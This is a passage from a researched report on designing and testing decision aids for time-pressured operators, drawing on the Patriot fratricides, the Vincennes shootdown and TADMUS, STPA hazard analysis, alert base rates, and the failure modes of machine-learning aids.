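The threshold is 3,000 because a system that fails once in 1,000 changes has only about a 5% chance of passing that many tests. If a system breaks the rule with probability *p* each time, its chance of passing *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. In general, *n* tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This bound applies to real use only if the simulated cases resemble the real ones.

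Patriot shows what happens without an effective record. According to *Machine Failing*, operational tests had already revealed that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the problem or added it to the operators' training. Many training exercises had also exposed the poor identification of friendly aircraft, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that this had never led to a robust fix. A record that linked a finding to no test would at least show that the work was unfinished. Records also help years later, when an engineer wants to delete a requirement that slows crews down and needs to know why it is there.

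### More requirements from the same findings

The Board's other findings can go through the same steps. The numbers in the following requirements are illustrative, and a real programme would have to justify each one.

*When a friendly aircraft sends no identification reply, the software must classify it as a missile on no more than one flight in 400,000.*

The rate is so low because there were so many flights. If the software had one chance to misclassify the aircraft on each of the 41,000 sorties, an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce about four misclassified aircraft in a month, and a rate of one in 400,000 would produce about 0.1. Testers would need 1.2 million simulated flights without an error to show the lower rate with 95% confidence, which is feasible for software running alone but not with human crews. Even this threshold may be too lenient, since several batteries could track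 the same aircraft, and the Board put the possible number of observations in the millions.

*When a Patriot radar reports a ballistic missile and no sensor of another type confirms it, the crew's screen must display this beside the track within two seconds.*

The words "of another type" matter because a second Patriot radar might repeat the first one's error. False tracks could appear when Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft. Testers could replay recorded interference and time the display.

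*In exercises in which the software misclassifies one track in 20, crews must withhold fire on at least 90% of the misclassified tracks and authorise fire in time on at least 95% of the real missiles.*

This requirement addresses the finding about trust and covers the crew and the software together. It has two halves because a crew that never fired would pass the first. To demonstrate the required 90% with 95% confidence, crews would have to withhold fire on 29 misclassified tracks in a row, and a test would need about 580 tracks to include those 29. That would take a lot of simulator time, but it is realistic.

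"Operators shall remain vigilant" is not a testable requirement, just as telling nurses to take more care is not. A tester cannot fail a design for violating it, so anyone would apply it only after an accident, when the operator has plainly missed something. After the shootdowns, a general asked how to establish vigilance when the job consists of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley replies that it is unrealistic to expect sustained vigilance of this kind. A designer who wants a crew to notice a wrong classification has to specify what they should notice, how soon and how often, and then test whether real crews manage it.

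### Looking for accidents that have not happened

All these requirements come from events in 2003. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) extends the search for requirements to accidents that have not happened. It uses the same model of controllers, feedback and beliefs as CAST, its counterpart for past accidents.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains STPA to beginners. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. The analyst then identifies how each command in the diagram could be unsafe, and finally works out scenarios in which each unsafe command could occur.

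Thomas (2013) lists four types of unsafe control action. The table applies them to Patriot.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| A command needed for safety is missing | The crew does not authorise fire at a real missile |
| Someone gives an unsafe command | The crew authorises fire at a friendly aircraft |
| A command comes too early or too late | Headquarters makes launchers ready before anyone has checked the target |
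| A command stops too soon or lasts too long | A battery stays in automatic mode after a raid, as friendly aircraft return |

A single launch has no duration, so the last type applies only to commands with a continuing effect, such as the choice of mode. Nothing in the published accounts of 2003 quite matches the last example, but the example could still lead to a requirement, for instance that automatic mode must end after ten minutes unless an officer renews it. An analyst would then have to ask the four questions about the ten-minute limit as well, because automatic mode could end in the middle of a second raid.

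The scenarios explain why a sensible controller might give an unsafe command. According to Thomas, accidents often happen when the controller's model of the process is wrong. The tactical director believed "ready" meant prepared, but a battery in automatic mode would fire on that command. The software's model was also wrong because it included a missile that did not exist. An analyst who looked for both errors would ask for better classification and a display that shows what the next command will cause.

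STPA cannot guarantee that the list of scenarios is complete. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, offers a formal structure for scenarios, partly because new practitioners get stuck at this step and partly to help reviewers find gaps. Someone who knows how people use the equipment still has to think of each scenario.

Investigators' categories can also inform requirements before an accident happens. Whitehead's (2020) thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Exploring the Use of Human Reliability and Accident Investigation Methods*, combines questions based on HFACS, the four-level classification of human causes, with estimates of how likely an operator is to make a mistake. A team answers the questions before it finalises a system's requirements. Whitehead tried this on electronic navigation charts and found that the interface and the operator's experience raised the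 chance of error most. The results resembled those of real accident investigations, which is encouraging but fairly weak evidence because the method borrows its categories from such investigations. Whitehead proposes an experiment with human subjects as the next step.

### Does AI help narrow the search?

Engineers may want a language model to write the first draft of an STPA, because the analysis of a large system can involve hundreds of commands. Siddique cites a 2024 study by Charalampidou and colleagues in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote. Newer models may well do better, but Siddique's concern about engineers who start from an AI's list would remain.

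Siddique's model quantifies that concern. Suppose an engineer working alone would find 85% of the hazards, and the AI would find 65%. If the AI writes the first draft, the engineer can add only hazards from the remaining 35%. The model then multiplies the engineer's ability to find them by 0.8 for the draft's framing of the problem, 0.3 for checking effort, 0.7 for self-doubt and 0.6 for a shorter schedule. The engineer therefore adds 0.35 × 0.85 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.03. Together they find 68%, which is less than the engineer would find alone. If the engineer works first and then asks the AI for gaps, the model gives 90%.

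These figures are assumptions, as Siddique says, and the harm follows almost directly from the four factors. Another formula, for teams whose members work separately and then merge their lists, gives 88% for three engineers and an AI. With the same values, it gives 84% for one engineer and an AI, which is impossible because the engineer alone finds 85% and merging lists cannot remove hazards. These percentages are therefore unsuitable for planning a project.

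The closest measured evidence in Siddique's paper is a field experiment with 758 business consultants, in which AI help reduced performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. But consulting tasks are very different from hazard analysis. A direct test would give several teams the same design with the same known hazards. Half would start from an AI's list of hazards, and half would see that list only after making their own. The researchers would then count the hazards each team found that were missing from the AI's list. Until someone runs this test, having engineers write their own list first takes some time but at least preserves a record of what they thought of without help.

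### Choosing a remedy

Analysts can usually address a hazard they have identified in several ways. Safety engineers commonly rank these remedies by how little they depend on someone noticing, remembering or deciding correctly. The table lists them from strongest to weakest.

| Remedy | Example for Patriot |
|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Disable automatic mode where there is no missile threat |
| Constrain the design | Let the system fire only at a track that an operator has authorised |
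| Alert the operator | Mark a missile track that only Patriot radars have detected |
| Change the procedure | Keep launchers on standby until someone has taken a second look |
| Train | Teach crews to question the software's classifications |

The standby rule changed the procedure, and it worked only while everyone remembered what ending standby would do. Similarly, pilots received new instructions after the first 737 MAX crash, and Boeing limited what the software could do after the second.

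The Army also changed its training in response. According to Hawley, crews learned how to query the system about its classifications, and instructors added incidents like those of 2003. Similar incidents still occurred in later operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. This suggests that the Army would have been unwise to rely on training alone. It does not prove that training fails, because the Army had not made the courses much longer and kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient.

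The ranking is a rule of thumb. A simple procedure that everyone follows can prevent more harm than a badly designed interlock that crews learn to bypass. The strongest remedy for one hazard can also create another. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This greatly reduced the danger to friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission, and it was luck that no more came.

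The Defense Science Board's main proposal, to give operators more involvement and control, is harder to classify. If this means a button that operators press whenever the software recommends it, the crew will trust the software as much as before despite the new design. If operators get independent information and time to use it, the proposal is much stronger. The Board did say that software, displays and training would all have to change. Only a test that included wrong recommendations would show which version the Army had built.

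### Why adding an alert often disappoints

Alerts are a popular remedy because they leave the rest of the design unchanged. An alert's value depends heavily on how rare the problem is. In an invented example, an ambulance service uses an aid that ranks emergency calls and gives five in every 1,000 a dangerously low priority. The service adds an alert that catches 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 5% of the other calls.

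| | Calls | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerously low priority | 5 | 4.5 |
| Correct priority | 995 | 49.75 |
| Total | 1,000 | 54.25 |

Only 4.5 of the 54.25 alerts are correct, or about 8%, so a dispatcher sees roughly 11 false alerts for every true one. If she gets used to dismissing alerts and dismisses half of the true ones, the service catches 2.25 of the five bad cases, or 45%, even though the supplier can accurately describe the alert as 90% sensitive.

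Catching more of the cases would barely help. Even if the system caught all five, only about 9% of its alerts would be right, because most would still come from the 995 calls that were fine. For half the alerts to be right, the share of fine calls it flags would have to fall from 5% to about 0.45%.

The alert can still be useful. If checking an alert takes one minute, the dispatchers spend less than an hour on checks per 1,000 calls and might save four lives. Many services would gladly accept that, provided the dispatchers still had time to check and kept doing so. When the work is fast-paced, they may have neither the time nor the patience. The captain of the John S. McCain had stopped trusting his steering system after a month with 63 alerts.

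A requirement for an alert should therefore specify more than the share of bad cases it catches. For this service, it could require that at least one alert in four be right, and that dispatchers correct at least 80% of the bad cases during a full shift at normal call volume. Testers would have to use a realistic share of bad cases, because the same alert would be right about 95% of the time in a trial where half the calls were bad, and dispatchers would have good reason to trust it.

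### Learning from two accidents

A design can fit the last accident too closely. Patriot's automatic procedure suited an attack by many missiles, but in 2003 there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft. A team that designed only for the conditions of 2003 would make the system slower to fire. The Defense Science Board expected future wars to be harder, with missiles and hostile aircraft attacking at the same time, and Hawley warns that crews who trust automation too little could be overwhelmed in a mass attack. Designers should therefore test any requirement to hold fire alongside a requirement to stop a raid.

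The standby rule shows that a fix can create a hazard of its own. It was a reasonable response to the loss of the Tornado, but it meant that an ordinary order could have lethal consequences. The people who introduced it were at war and had only days to think. An analyst with an hour to spare might have asked what would happen if a launcher became ready while a track was waiting, though that question is far more obvious now than it was then. Analysts should ask the four STPA questions about every fix before people rely on it.

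Two shootdowns are also too few to measure a rate. If such events occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average is about 0.2 to 7 per campaign of this size. If the Army fixed nothing and the true average was two, a second campaign of the same size would still have about a one in seven chance of passing without a shootdown. Many people would then conclude that the Army had fixed the problem.

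Near misses provide far more data than accidents. One American pilot said that Patriot radars regularly locked on to friendly aircraft, and each event could have shown which routes, radar positions and software settings caused the error. Near misses are also a biased sample, because people report the frightening ones, but an engineer can learn more from 200 near misses than from two accidents.

### Who writes the requirements?

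Jeffrey Ding, who traced the McCain's console back to its purchase, argues that many military accidents begin earlier, in a development process that shuts users out. In the "waterfall" model, the buyer fixes the requirements first, engineers then design and build to them, and soldiers test the result at the end. *Machine Failing* describes three ways this leads to accidents: interfaces are hard to use, developers don't know how people will use the system, and known problems become too expensive to fix.

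Patriot offers examples of each. Hawley told Ding that one early interface was so sensitive that an insect could change its settings by landing on it. The Army had already paid for the interface and fielded it anyway. In 1991 a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran prevented a battery in Saudi Arabia from stopping an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but they had not given it priority because they did not expect crews to run the system for so long without restarting it.

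Ding contrasts his theory with the two older ones. A normal accident theorist would point to the F-18 case, where interference, a new procedure and a tightly timed system combined in a way that was hard to predict. Researchers on high-reliability organisations would point to inexperienced crews whom the Army had taught to trust the software. Ding replies that the identification problems were well known, and that even an expert crew would have had little time or information to overrule the system.

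He makes a good case that these problems started early, but it does not rule out the other two explanations. Much of his evidence on Patriot comes from Hawley, who blames the waterfall process too. Hawley also describes the shootdowns as normal accidents and wants Patriot units to adopt the habits of high-reliability organisations. All three explanations can be partly true of the same battery.

Ding's positive example is the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. The US Air Force planned flights with software that its own developers had built in short cycles with users, and when the tool began to fail under the load, the team fixed it within 12 hours. This shows the value of developers who can respond quickly. But this was scheduling software, and a team that changed a weapon's software in 12 hours would have little time to test the change.

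Involving users early would probably have improved Patriot's displays and exposed more of its mistakes. But it could not have tested the standby rule, which nobody thought of until after the Tornado was lost. To catch that hazard, the crews would have needed to try the new rule in a simulator before adopting it, with someone present who knew what the software would do when a launcher became ready.

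## What did the US Navy build after the Vincennes shootdown, and did it work?

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew thought the airliner was a fighter descending towards them. The Navy later sponsored research into how officers make decisions under pressure. The researchers built a prototype decision aid and tested it with experienced officers, so the case can be followed from the accident investigation to a test of the remedy.

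### Seven minutes

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many ships and aircraft at once and displays them to officers in the combat information centre. Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, so the officers had to work that out. They were also fighting Iranian gunboats that morning. One gun had jammed, and the ship once turned so sharply at 30 knots that it heeled over.

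Flight 655 took off during this battle from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used, and headed towards the ship on its way to Dubai. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. The captain, Will Rogers, learned of a possible threat about four minutes before that decision, and had less than a minute left once the aircraft came within ten miles. He had reason to expect an attack, because American intelligence had warned of one over the holiday weekend, Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and the aircraft did not answer the ship's radio warnings.

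| What the crew believed | What investigators found |
|---|---|
| The aircraft sent a military code that Iranian F-14s used | The airliner sent only an ordinary code of the kind civil aircraft use |
| It was descending towards the ship | It was climbing |
| It had left the airliners' usual route | It was 3 or 4 miles from the centre line of a corridor 20 miles wide |

Aircraft carry transponders, which answer a radio query with a code. An operator on the Vincennes queried the area around Bandar Abbas and received a military code. The equipment did not follow the airliner as it flew away, so the operator had to adjust the range by hand to keep querying it. The wrong code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, because unusual atmospheric conditions carried its signal further than normal. The operator announced an F-14, and most of the team accepted this.

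The altitude error is harder to explain. The tactical information coordinator repeatedly reported that the aircraft was losing 1,000 feet per mile, although the readout at his station should have shown it climbing. Rogers's adviser on air warfare had a similar readout in front of him but passed the reports on without checking it. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said afterwards. Twenty to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, Rogers decided to fire, when the airliner was above 13,000 feet.

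The ship's computers had the correct altitude, but the four large screens that Rogers and his senior officers relied on could not show altitude in real time. They showed an aircraft's position and speed. To find out whether it was climbing, an officer had to read its altitude from a smaller display, remember it and compare it with a later reading.

The crew's beliefs also reached the public. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first said the airliner had been diving outside its normal corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The investigation found that it had been climbing inside the corridor.

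### Stress, design or command?

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that battle stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an event reject or misread information that does not fit.

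The finding about stress is plausible but hard to check, and the two medical officers arrived only after the formal hearings had closed. Stress also does little to explain the false F-14 code, which the equipment did receive. Fogarty worked for General George Crist, who headed the command responsible for the Gulf, so the inquiry lacked the independence that European rules require of civil investigators. In response to the stress finding, Crist suggested that the Navy measure the effects of stress in battle simulations and choose crews with "the highest personal suitability".

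The senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because Rogers would still have faced an unidentified aircraft that was approaching, silent and low enough to attack. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. If Crowe was right, showing the altitude trend would probably not have saved the airliner, but he still recommended that the Navy consider adding it to the large screens. He also said the captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest.

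*Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) cites W. P. Gruner's argument that the Aegis system was poorly suited to people in rapid combat because computers could present data much faster than anyone could understand it. Five psychologists who testified to Congress blamed the shootdown on intense stress combined with complex technology. Jeffrey Ding also looks for causes in how the Navy developed the Aegis software.

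Dotterway's master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), offers a more specific explanation, that the crew failed to tell two aircraft apart. She concluded this by comparing the recorded data with what the crew remembered. Her analysis supported an argument by Rogers about track numbers, the labels that crews use to refer to contacts. In the usual account, the Vincennes first labelled the airliner 4474, while a nearby frigate was tracking it as 4131. When the ships' linked computers matched the two tracks, they kept 4131. The number 4474 then went to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who entered 4474 after that would have seen that aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's.

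This would explain why several people made the same mistake in the same direction. They may also have simply repeated one another, since the investigation could not establish whether the others who believed in the descent had reached that view independently. Dotterway drew partly on interviews with Rogers, who had an obvious interest in an explanation that did not depend on his crew's judgment. But a designer does not have to settle the question before removing the hazard:

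*When the system changes a track's number, it must not reuse the old number for 30 minutes, and anyone who enters the old number during that time must see the new one.*

Commanders' decisions mattered too. Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer to a seat beside him, which left an inexperienced officer in the post normally responsible for double-checking the reports. A fuller copy of the Department of Defense investigation shows that American forces in the region had instructions to label every contact from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The Vincennes crew therefore started with a hostile label and needed evidence to remove it. Crist ordered a correction to these instructions.

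*Iran Air Flight 655*, an encyclopedia article, reports that some analysts blamed Rogers for being too aggressive, while others pointed to wider problems on the ship. David Carlson, who commanded a nearby frigate that day, was one of his critics. In 1992 Crowe acknowledged that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters. A better display might have helped the crew identify the airliner, but it would not have kept the ship out of a gun battle beneath an air corridor.

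The official review found no culpable conduct on board. Crist sent the air-warfare adviser a letter of censure, but the defence secretary had it withdrawn.

### How officers decide

The research programme was called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Program Study* (Riffenburgh, 1991) describes it as a joint effort by a Navy research centre in San Diego and a training centre in Orlando. The 1987 attack on the frigate USS Stark had also prompted the programme. The Stark's captain did not fire at an approaching Iraqi jet, which then hit his ship with missiles and killed dozens of sailors. An aid that only made captains slower to fire might have prevented the Vincennes shootdown but made another disaster like the Stark more likely.

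The researchers first needed to know how officers make decisions. George Kaempf and colleagues analysed 14 real incidents and identified 183 decisions by senior officers in the combat centres of Aegis cruisers. Of these, 103 were about what was happening and 80 were about what to do.

In about 87% of the judgments about what was happening, officers used *feature matching*, comparing the situation's features with those of situations they already knew. For example, an aircraft that takes off from a military base, flies straight at the ship and ignores warnings looks like an attack. In 12% they used *story generation*, building an explanation for evidence that was new to them or contradictory. Hutchins and colleagues give 13% for the same analysis.

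Feature matching is the kind of recognition that Gary Klein found in other experienced people. In his model of *recognition-primed decisions*, an officer who recognizes a familiar situation thinks of a response, along with realistic goals, the signs to watch and what should happen next. In a simple case, the officer then acts. If the case is harder, the officer first imagines carrying out the response to look for problems, and if there is a serious one, changes the response or tries the next most typical one.

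The theory of story building comes from research on jurors. A juror who hears conflicting testimony tries to find a consistent story that explains most of the evidence. The juror is more confident in the story if no other does this equally well, and then looks for the verdict that best fits it. An officer does something similar when an aircraft flies like an airliner but sends a military code.

Officers also relied on recognition in about 95% of the 80 decisions about what to do, and compared several options in only 5%. Only 20 of the 80 decisions were meant to end the incident. In the others, officers sought more information, managed their resources or moved into a better position. The researchers concluded that an aid should mainly help officers understand the situation, because an officer who understood it would usually know what to do.

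The percentages depend on how analysts coded each decision, and Kaempf's team worked for Klein's company, so they may have found it easy to see recognition in the accounts. Even a much lower figure would have led to a similar design. A more serious concern is that the Vincennes crew's fast recognition was wrong. They mistook an airliner for an attacking F-14, which made later evidence against an attack harder to notice. A display that only made recognition faster could have made this problem worse.

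### What went wrong in the simulator

The researchers next studied the mistakes officers made with existing displays. They used a simulator with six workstations and set their scenarios in the Persian Gulf, where neutral and hostile aircraft flew close together. Most scenarios had no clear right answer. Like many real encounters, they ended when the aircraft flew away.

In *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins and Kowalski (1993) counted 148 errors in ten pilot sessions. The most common error was losing track of the overall picture, which happened 33 times, more than half of them in one scenario. In another 21 cases, teams did not act on information that someone had passed on. One team repeatedly used a neutral aircraft's number when it meant a hostile one, including when giving orders. The team made this mistake without a computer reassigning the number.

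Hutchins and colleagues then tested six pairs of experienced officers, each made up of a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, who directs the fighting on the captain's behalf. The scenarios lasted about 25 minutes and included 11 to 14 contacts that needed attention. The officers took only about half the actions that the rules of engagement required. They also made an average of 14 errors that could have led to deaths or serious political embarrassment. Two involved firing at an aircraft without first taking required steps, such as warning it.

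Many mistakes were failures of memory. Officers remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, confused track 7003 with 7033, or forgot whether they had already warned someone. The displays help explain these mistakes, because an officer might have to remember that contact 7022 had been at 14,000 feet a minute earlier, read its current altitude of 10,000 and do the subtraction, while keeping track of several other aircraft the same way. Other mistakes were errors of judgment. Some officers kept their first assessment of an aircraft whatever it did later, and others judged an aircraft by old intelligence or by what a similar one had done.

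These results support the design explanation of the Vincennes shootdown, since experienced officers made related mistakes in a simulator where no lives were at risk. They do not rule out stress as a cause, because the researchers designed the scenarios to be stressful. The results also show that designers could make progress by reducing what officers had to remember, without first deciding how much of the original error was due to fear.

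### From errors to displays

The researchers designed the aid as a set of display modules, each meant to prevent particular errors. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison) describes an early version with six modules. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes a revised version on two touch screens.

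| Error in the simulator | Response in the design |
|---|---|
| Remembering a climb as a descent | An arrow beside the altitude that points up, down or level |
| Forgetting what an aircraft has done | A track history, which plots its altitude against its distance from the ship |
| Forgetting warnings and other required actions | A response timeline, with the earliest and latest point for each action |
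| Keeping the first assessment despite new facts | A list of evidence for and against the assessment, with its assumptions |
| Concentrating on one aircraft and missing others | A row of the most urgent contacts, which changes order as priorities change |

The track history showed an officer the path of a selected aircraft from the side, along with the areas that the aircraft's weapons and the ship's own could reach. The officer could see immediately whether the aircraft was climbing and whether it was close enough to attack, without doing arithmetic, remembering earlier numbers or asking a colleague about a missile's range.

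The response timeline showed each planned action as a bar on a scale of distance. As the aircraft approached, a pointer moved along the scale, and colours distinguished completed actions from those still to do. An officer could see, for example, that the time for a warning was running out and that nobody had sent one.

The evidence list was meant for ambiguous cases. For flight 655, it might have looked like this:

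| Assessment: hostile aircraft | |
|---|---|
| Evidence for | It left an airfield that fighters use, is heading for the ship and does not answer |
| Evidence against | It is climbing inside an air corridor and sending an ordinary civil code |
| Assumptions | The military code came from this aircraft, and it carries a weapon that can hit a ship |

This would have shown the climb to officers who were hearing about a descent, and shown them that the case for an F-14 relied on a single signal. But the computer could have listed the military code as plain evidence for an attack, since the crew had received it. The assumption about where the code came from would appear only if a designer had anticipated that it might have come from elsewhere. If someone entered an old track number, the aid could also have displayed accurate data for the wrong aircraft. None of the modules addressed the reuse of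 track numbers.

### Why the aid left the decision to officers

In 1993 Hutchins and Kowalski still planned to have the aid reduce clutter by hiding contacts that seemed unimportant. By 1996 the researchers had decided against filtering. Officers who tried early versions said they wanted the original data when deciding whether to fire. A filter would also hide any dangerous aircraft that the software had wrongly classified as harmless.

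The researchers distinguished between a *command display*, which tells users what to do, and a *status display*, which shows them what is happening. Someone who sees only the word "engage" has to infer the reason. Hutchins and colleagues cite research in which status displays helped people understand the state of a system more accurately. They therefore built the aid mainly from status displays and left the decision to fire with the officers.

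The aid still labelled contacts as threats or non-threats, ranked them by urgency and prompted officers to act. In the terms of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, it automated much of information analysis and some of action selection. A busy officer who looked only at the most urgent contacts would depend on the ranking almost as much as on a filter, though the other contacts would remain available.

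### The test

Morrison and colleagues tested the early version with eight experienced teams. Each team completed four scenarios, two with its usual displays alone and two with the aid as well, for a total of 32 runs. The researchers trained the teams on both arrangements and varied the order so that practice would not consistently favour either one.

Observers checked once a minute whether the officers were looking at the aid, and found that they were in 66% of the checks. The measured results were mostly favourable:

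| Measure | Result with the aid |
|---|---|
| Critical contacts identified early and midway through a scenario | Significantly more |
| Critical contacts identified late in a scenario | No clear difference |
| Timely defensive action against imminent threats | Significantly more likely |
| Warning aircraft or aiming fire-control radar at them | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of sensor data | Significantly fewer |
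| Share of conversation about critical contacts | No significant difference |

The researchers measured how well officers identified critical contacts by stopping at set times to ask them which aircraft mattered most, then comparing their answers with those of five independent experts. The benefit appeared early and was gone by the late stage, when the dangerous aircraft may have been obvious on any display. An early benefit is still useful because an officer who notices a threat sooner has more options.

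The change in conversation is some of the best evidence that the displays worked as intended. About 20% of messages were requests or corrections to clear something up. With the aid, fewer of these concerned speed, altitude or electronic signals, all of which it displayed. Questions about where a contact was on the map were as common as before, and the tested version was not connected to the map. If officers had talked less only because the aid was new, questions of every kind would probably have fallen.

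The result for warnings and radar is less convincing. The researchers had predicted that teams with the aid would take these provocative actions later, because they would understand the situation better. They found no difference in how many aircraft the teams warned or targeted with radar. Several experts then said that these actions might not be a good measure, because a commander could reasonably avoid provoking an aircraft near the coast. They may be right, but they offered this explanation after the result, so it needs a new test.

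Officers rated the aid 5.97 out of 7 for usefulness and 4.16 out of 5 for ease of use. Morrison and colleagues suggest that it increased confidence and reduced workload, but they report no direct measurements of either.

### How much the test can show

Eight teams is a small sample. The reported fall in exchanges of sensor data only just passes the usual threshold for significance (*t* = 2.16 with 15 degrees of freedom). Fifteen degrees of freedom imply 16 separate comparisons, but there were only eight teams, and two results from the same team are likely to be similar. With eight comparisons, the same *t* value would narrowly miss the threshold. The researchers also tested many measures, so one or two could have come out significant by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for all the significant results, because they all favour the aid.

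The experts who judged the teams' actions may have known which display each team was using. Morrison and colleagues do not say that they hid this from the experts.

The clear improvement in teams' actions was in defending the ship, which would have helped the Stark. The largest gap is that Morrison and colleagues do not report whether teams with the aid were less likely to fire at a harmless aircraft, the mistake made by the Vincennes that started the research. Officers thought the evidence list would help prevent such mistakes, but this was only their opinion.

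The experiment was too small anyway to show whether the aid reduced improper firings. In the earlier study of six pairs, officers fired improperly in two of 24 runs. At that rate, 16 runs without the aid would include only one or two such cases. Researchers would need more than 500 runs with each display to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the rate. A more practical test would use scenarios that closely resemble the Vincennes shootdown, with a false identification and a harmless aircraft flying straight at the ship, so that mistakes would happen often enough to measure.

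The researchers also did not test the modules separately, because they lacked the resources. We therefore cannot tell whether the track history produced most of the effect or whether the evidence list had any effect at all. Officers most often used the modules for quick judgments, and they valued the evidence list mainly when they had time to read it. Rogers had less than a minute at the end. The list might have helped his advisers in the minutes before that, but only if they had doubted the F-14 identification enough to look at it.

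One module shows why testing was necessary. "Comparison to norms" used coloured squares to show how closely an aircraft matched the usual pattern of a threat. Officers relied heavily on feature matching, so the theory suggested they would find this module especially helpful. But they disliked it and did not use it as intended, so the researchers dropped it. The module had also displayed details of electronic signals, which probably helped reduce officers' questions about those signals. The revised version moved these details to another part of the screen.

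Morrison and colleagues describe that revised version in most detail, but their results come from an earlier one. In the revision, they connected it to the map and added suggestions from the officers. They do not say whether the tested version already had the altitude arrow, the feature most closely tied to the false reports on the Vincennes. The experiment did not measure the arrow's value, though it seems almost obvious.

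### After the prototype

Research on the aid continued for at least three years. *A benchmark usability study of the tactical decision making under stress* (Schmorrow, 1998) examined how easy it was to use. By June 1999, Johnston, Paris and Smith were testing it together with training the programme had developed, as described in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*. They planned to compare eight teams that had both with eight that had neither, and four teams had finished. Another five had used the aid without the training, mainly to help the researchers refine the procedure. The planned comparison could show whether the aid and training helped when used together, but not how much of any benefit came from the aid.

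At that stage the aid was still a research prototype that ran beside a simulator. The published tests do not show that it improved decisions on a ship at sea, where it would have had to work with live sensors and tired crews. The training was somewhat closer to use because researchers had adapted one teamwork course for instructors on ships. Johnston and Paris report that several kinds of training, including practice under stress and critical thinking, improved performance in experiments. Training might have helped the adviser on the Vincennes, who did not look at the correct altitude displayed in front of him.

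### What carries over to aids that learn from data

The TADMUS aid compared measurements with ranges that people had chosen, and raised alerts when an aircraft met preset criteria. Its designers could therefore say exactly why it called something a threat, and the evidence list could show those reasons. An aid that learns from thousands of past radar tracks may contain no such list of reasons. Its designers could add software that generates reasons, but these might sound convincing without matching how the model reached its answer.

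Other parts of the design would transfer more easily. An altitude arrow and a track history come directly from measurements, so officers could use them to check a learned model's classification. The check would not be fully independent if the model and the display used the same faulty radar data or both followed the wrong track.

The experiment also does not show whether officers would notice when an aid was wrong. Morrison and colleagues do not report separate results for cases in which the aid had misjudged a contact, so the study provides little evidence about automation bias. The officers asked to be able to override the aid's priorities and threat assessments, so they had presumably disagreed with it at times, but the paper does not report how often this happened or whether the officers were right.

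## Which kinds of AI help improve decisions made under time pressure?

In most of the cases so far, people wrote the rules that the machine followed. To build an aid based on machine learning, developers instead use an algorithm that adjusts a statistical model until its outputs fit thousands of past examples, such as emergency calls and what later happened to the patients. These models can pick up patterns that no expert could write down, but users find their failures harder to predict.

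### How learned aids fail

A mode error has a visible setting behind it, so pilots who know that their aircraft is in "alternate law" can in principle work out what it will no longer do for them. A learned model has no such setting, and it might rank calls about chest pain well but badly underrate the same complaint when the caller speaks through an interpreter. Nothing on the screen would change, so dispatchers could discover the problem only by handling many such calls and learning what happened to the patients.

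Models also tend to do worse on cases that differ from their training data. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues checked a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model missed about two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all admitted patients. This was much worse than its developer had reported. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), machine-learning researchers mostly assume that someone has already collected the data, while safety engineers specify what data they need and how good it must be. For example, a safety engineer at an ambulance service would ask for data that included calls made through interpreters before anyone trained the model.

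An update can make a model more accurate but also more dangerous. In a hypothetical example, a model gives the wrong priority to 100 out of 1,000 calls, all from callers who can't say where they are. Dispatchers learn to check these calls and catch 80 of the errors, so 20 get through. An update then reduces the errors to 60 but scatters them among calls for which dispatchers have learned to trust the model. They catch only ten, so 50 get through. In experiments published in 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that an update that made a model more accurate could make its users perform worse.

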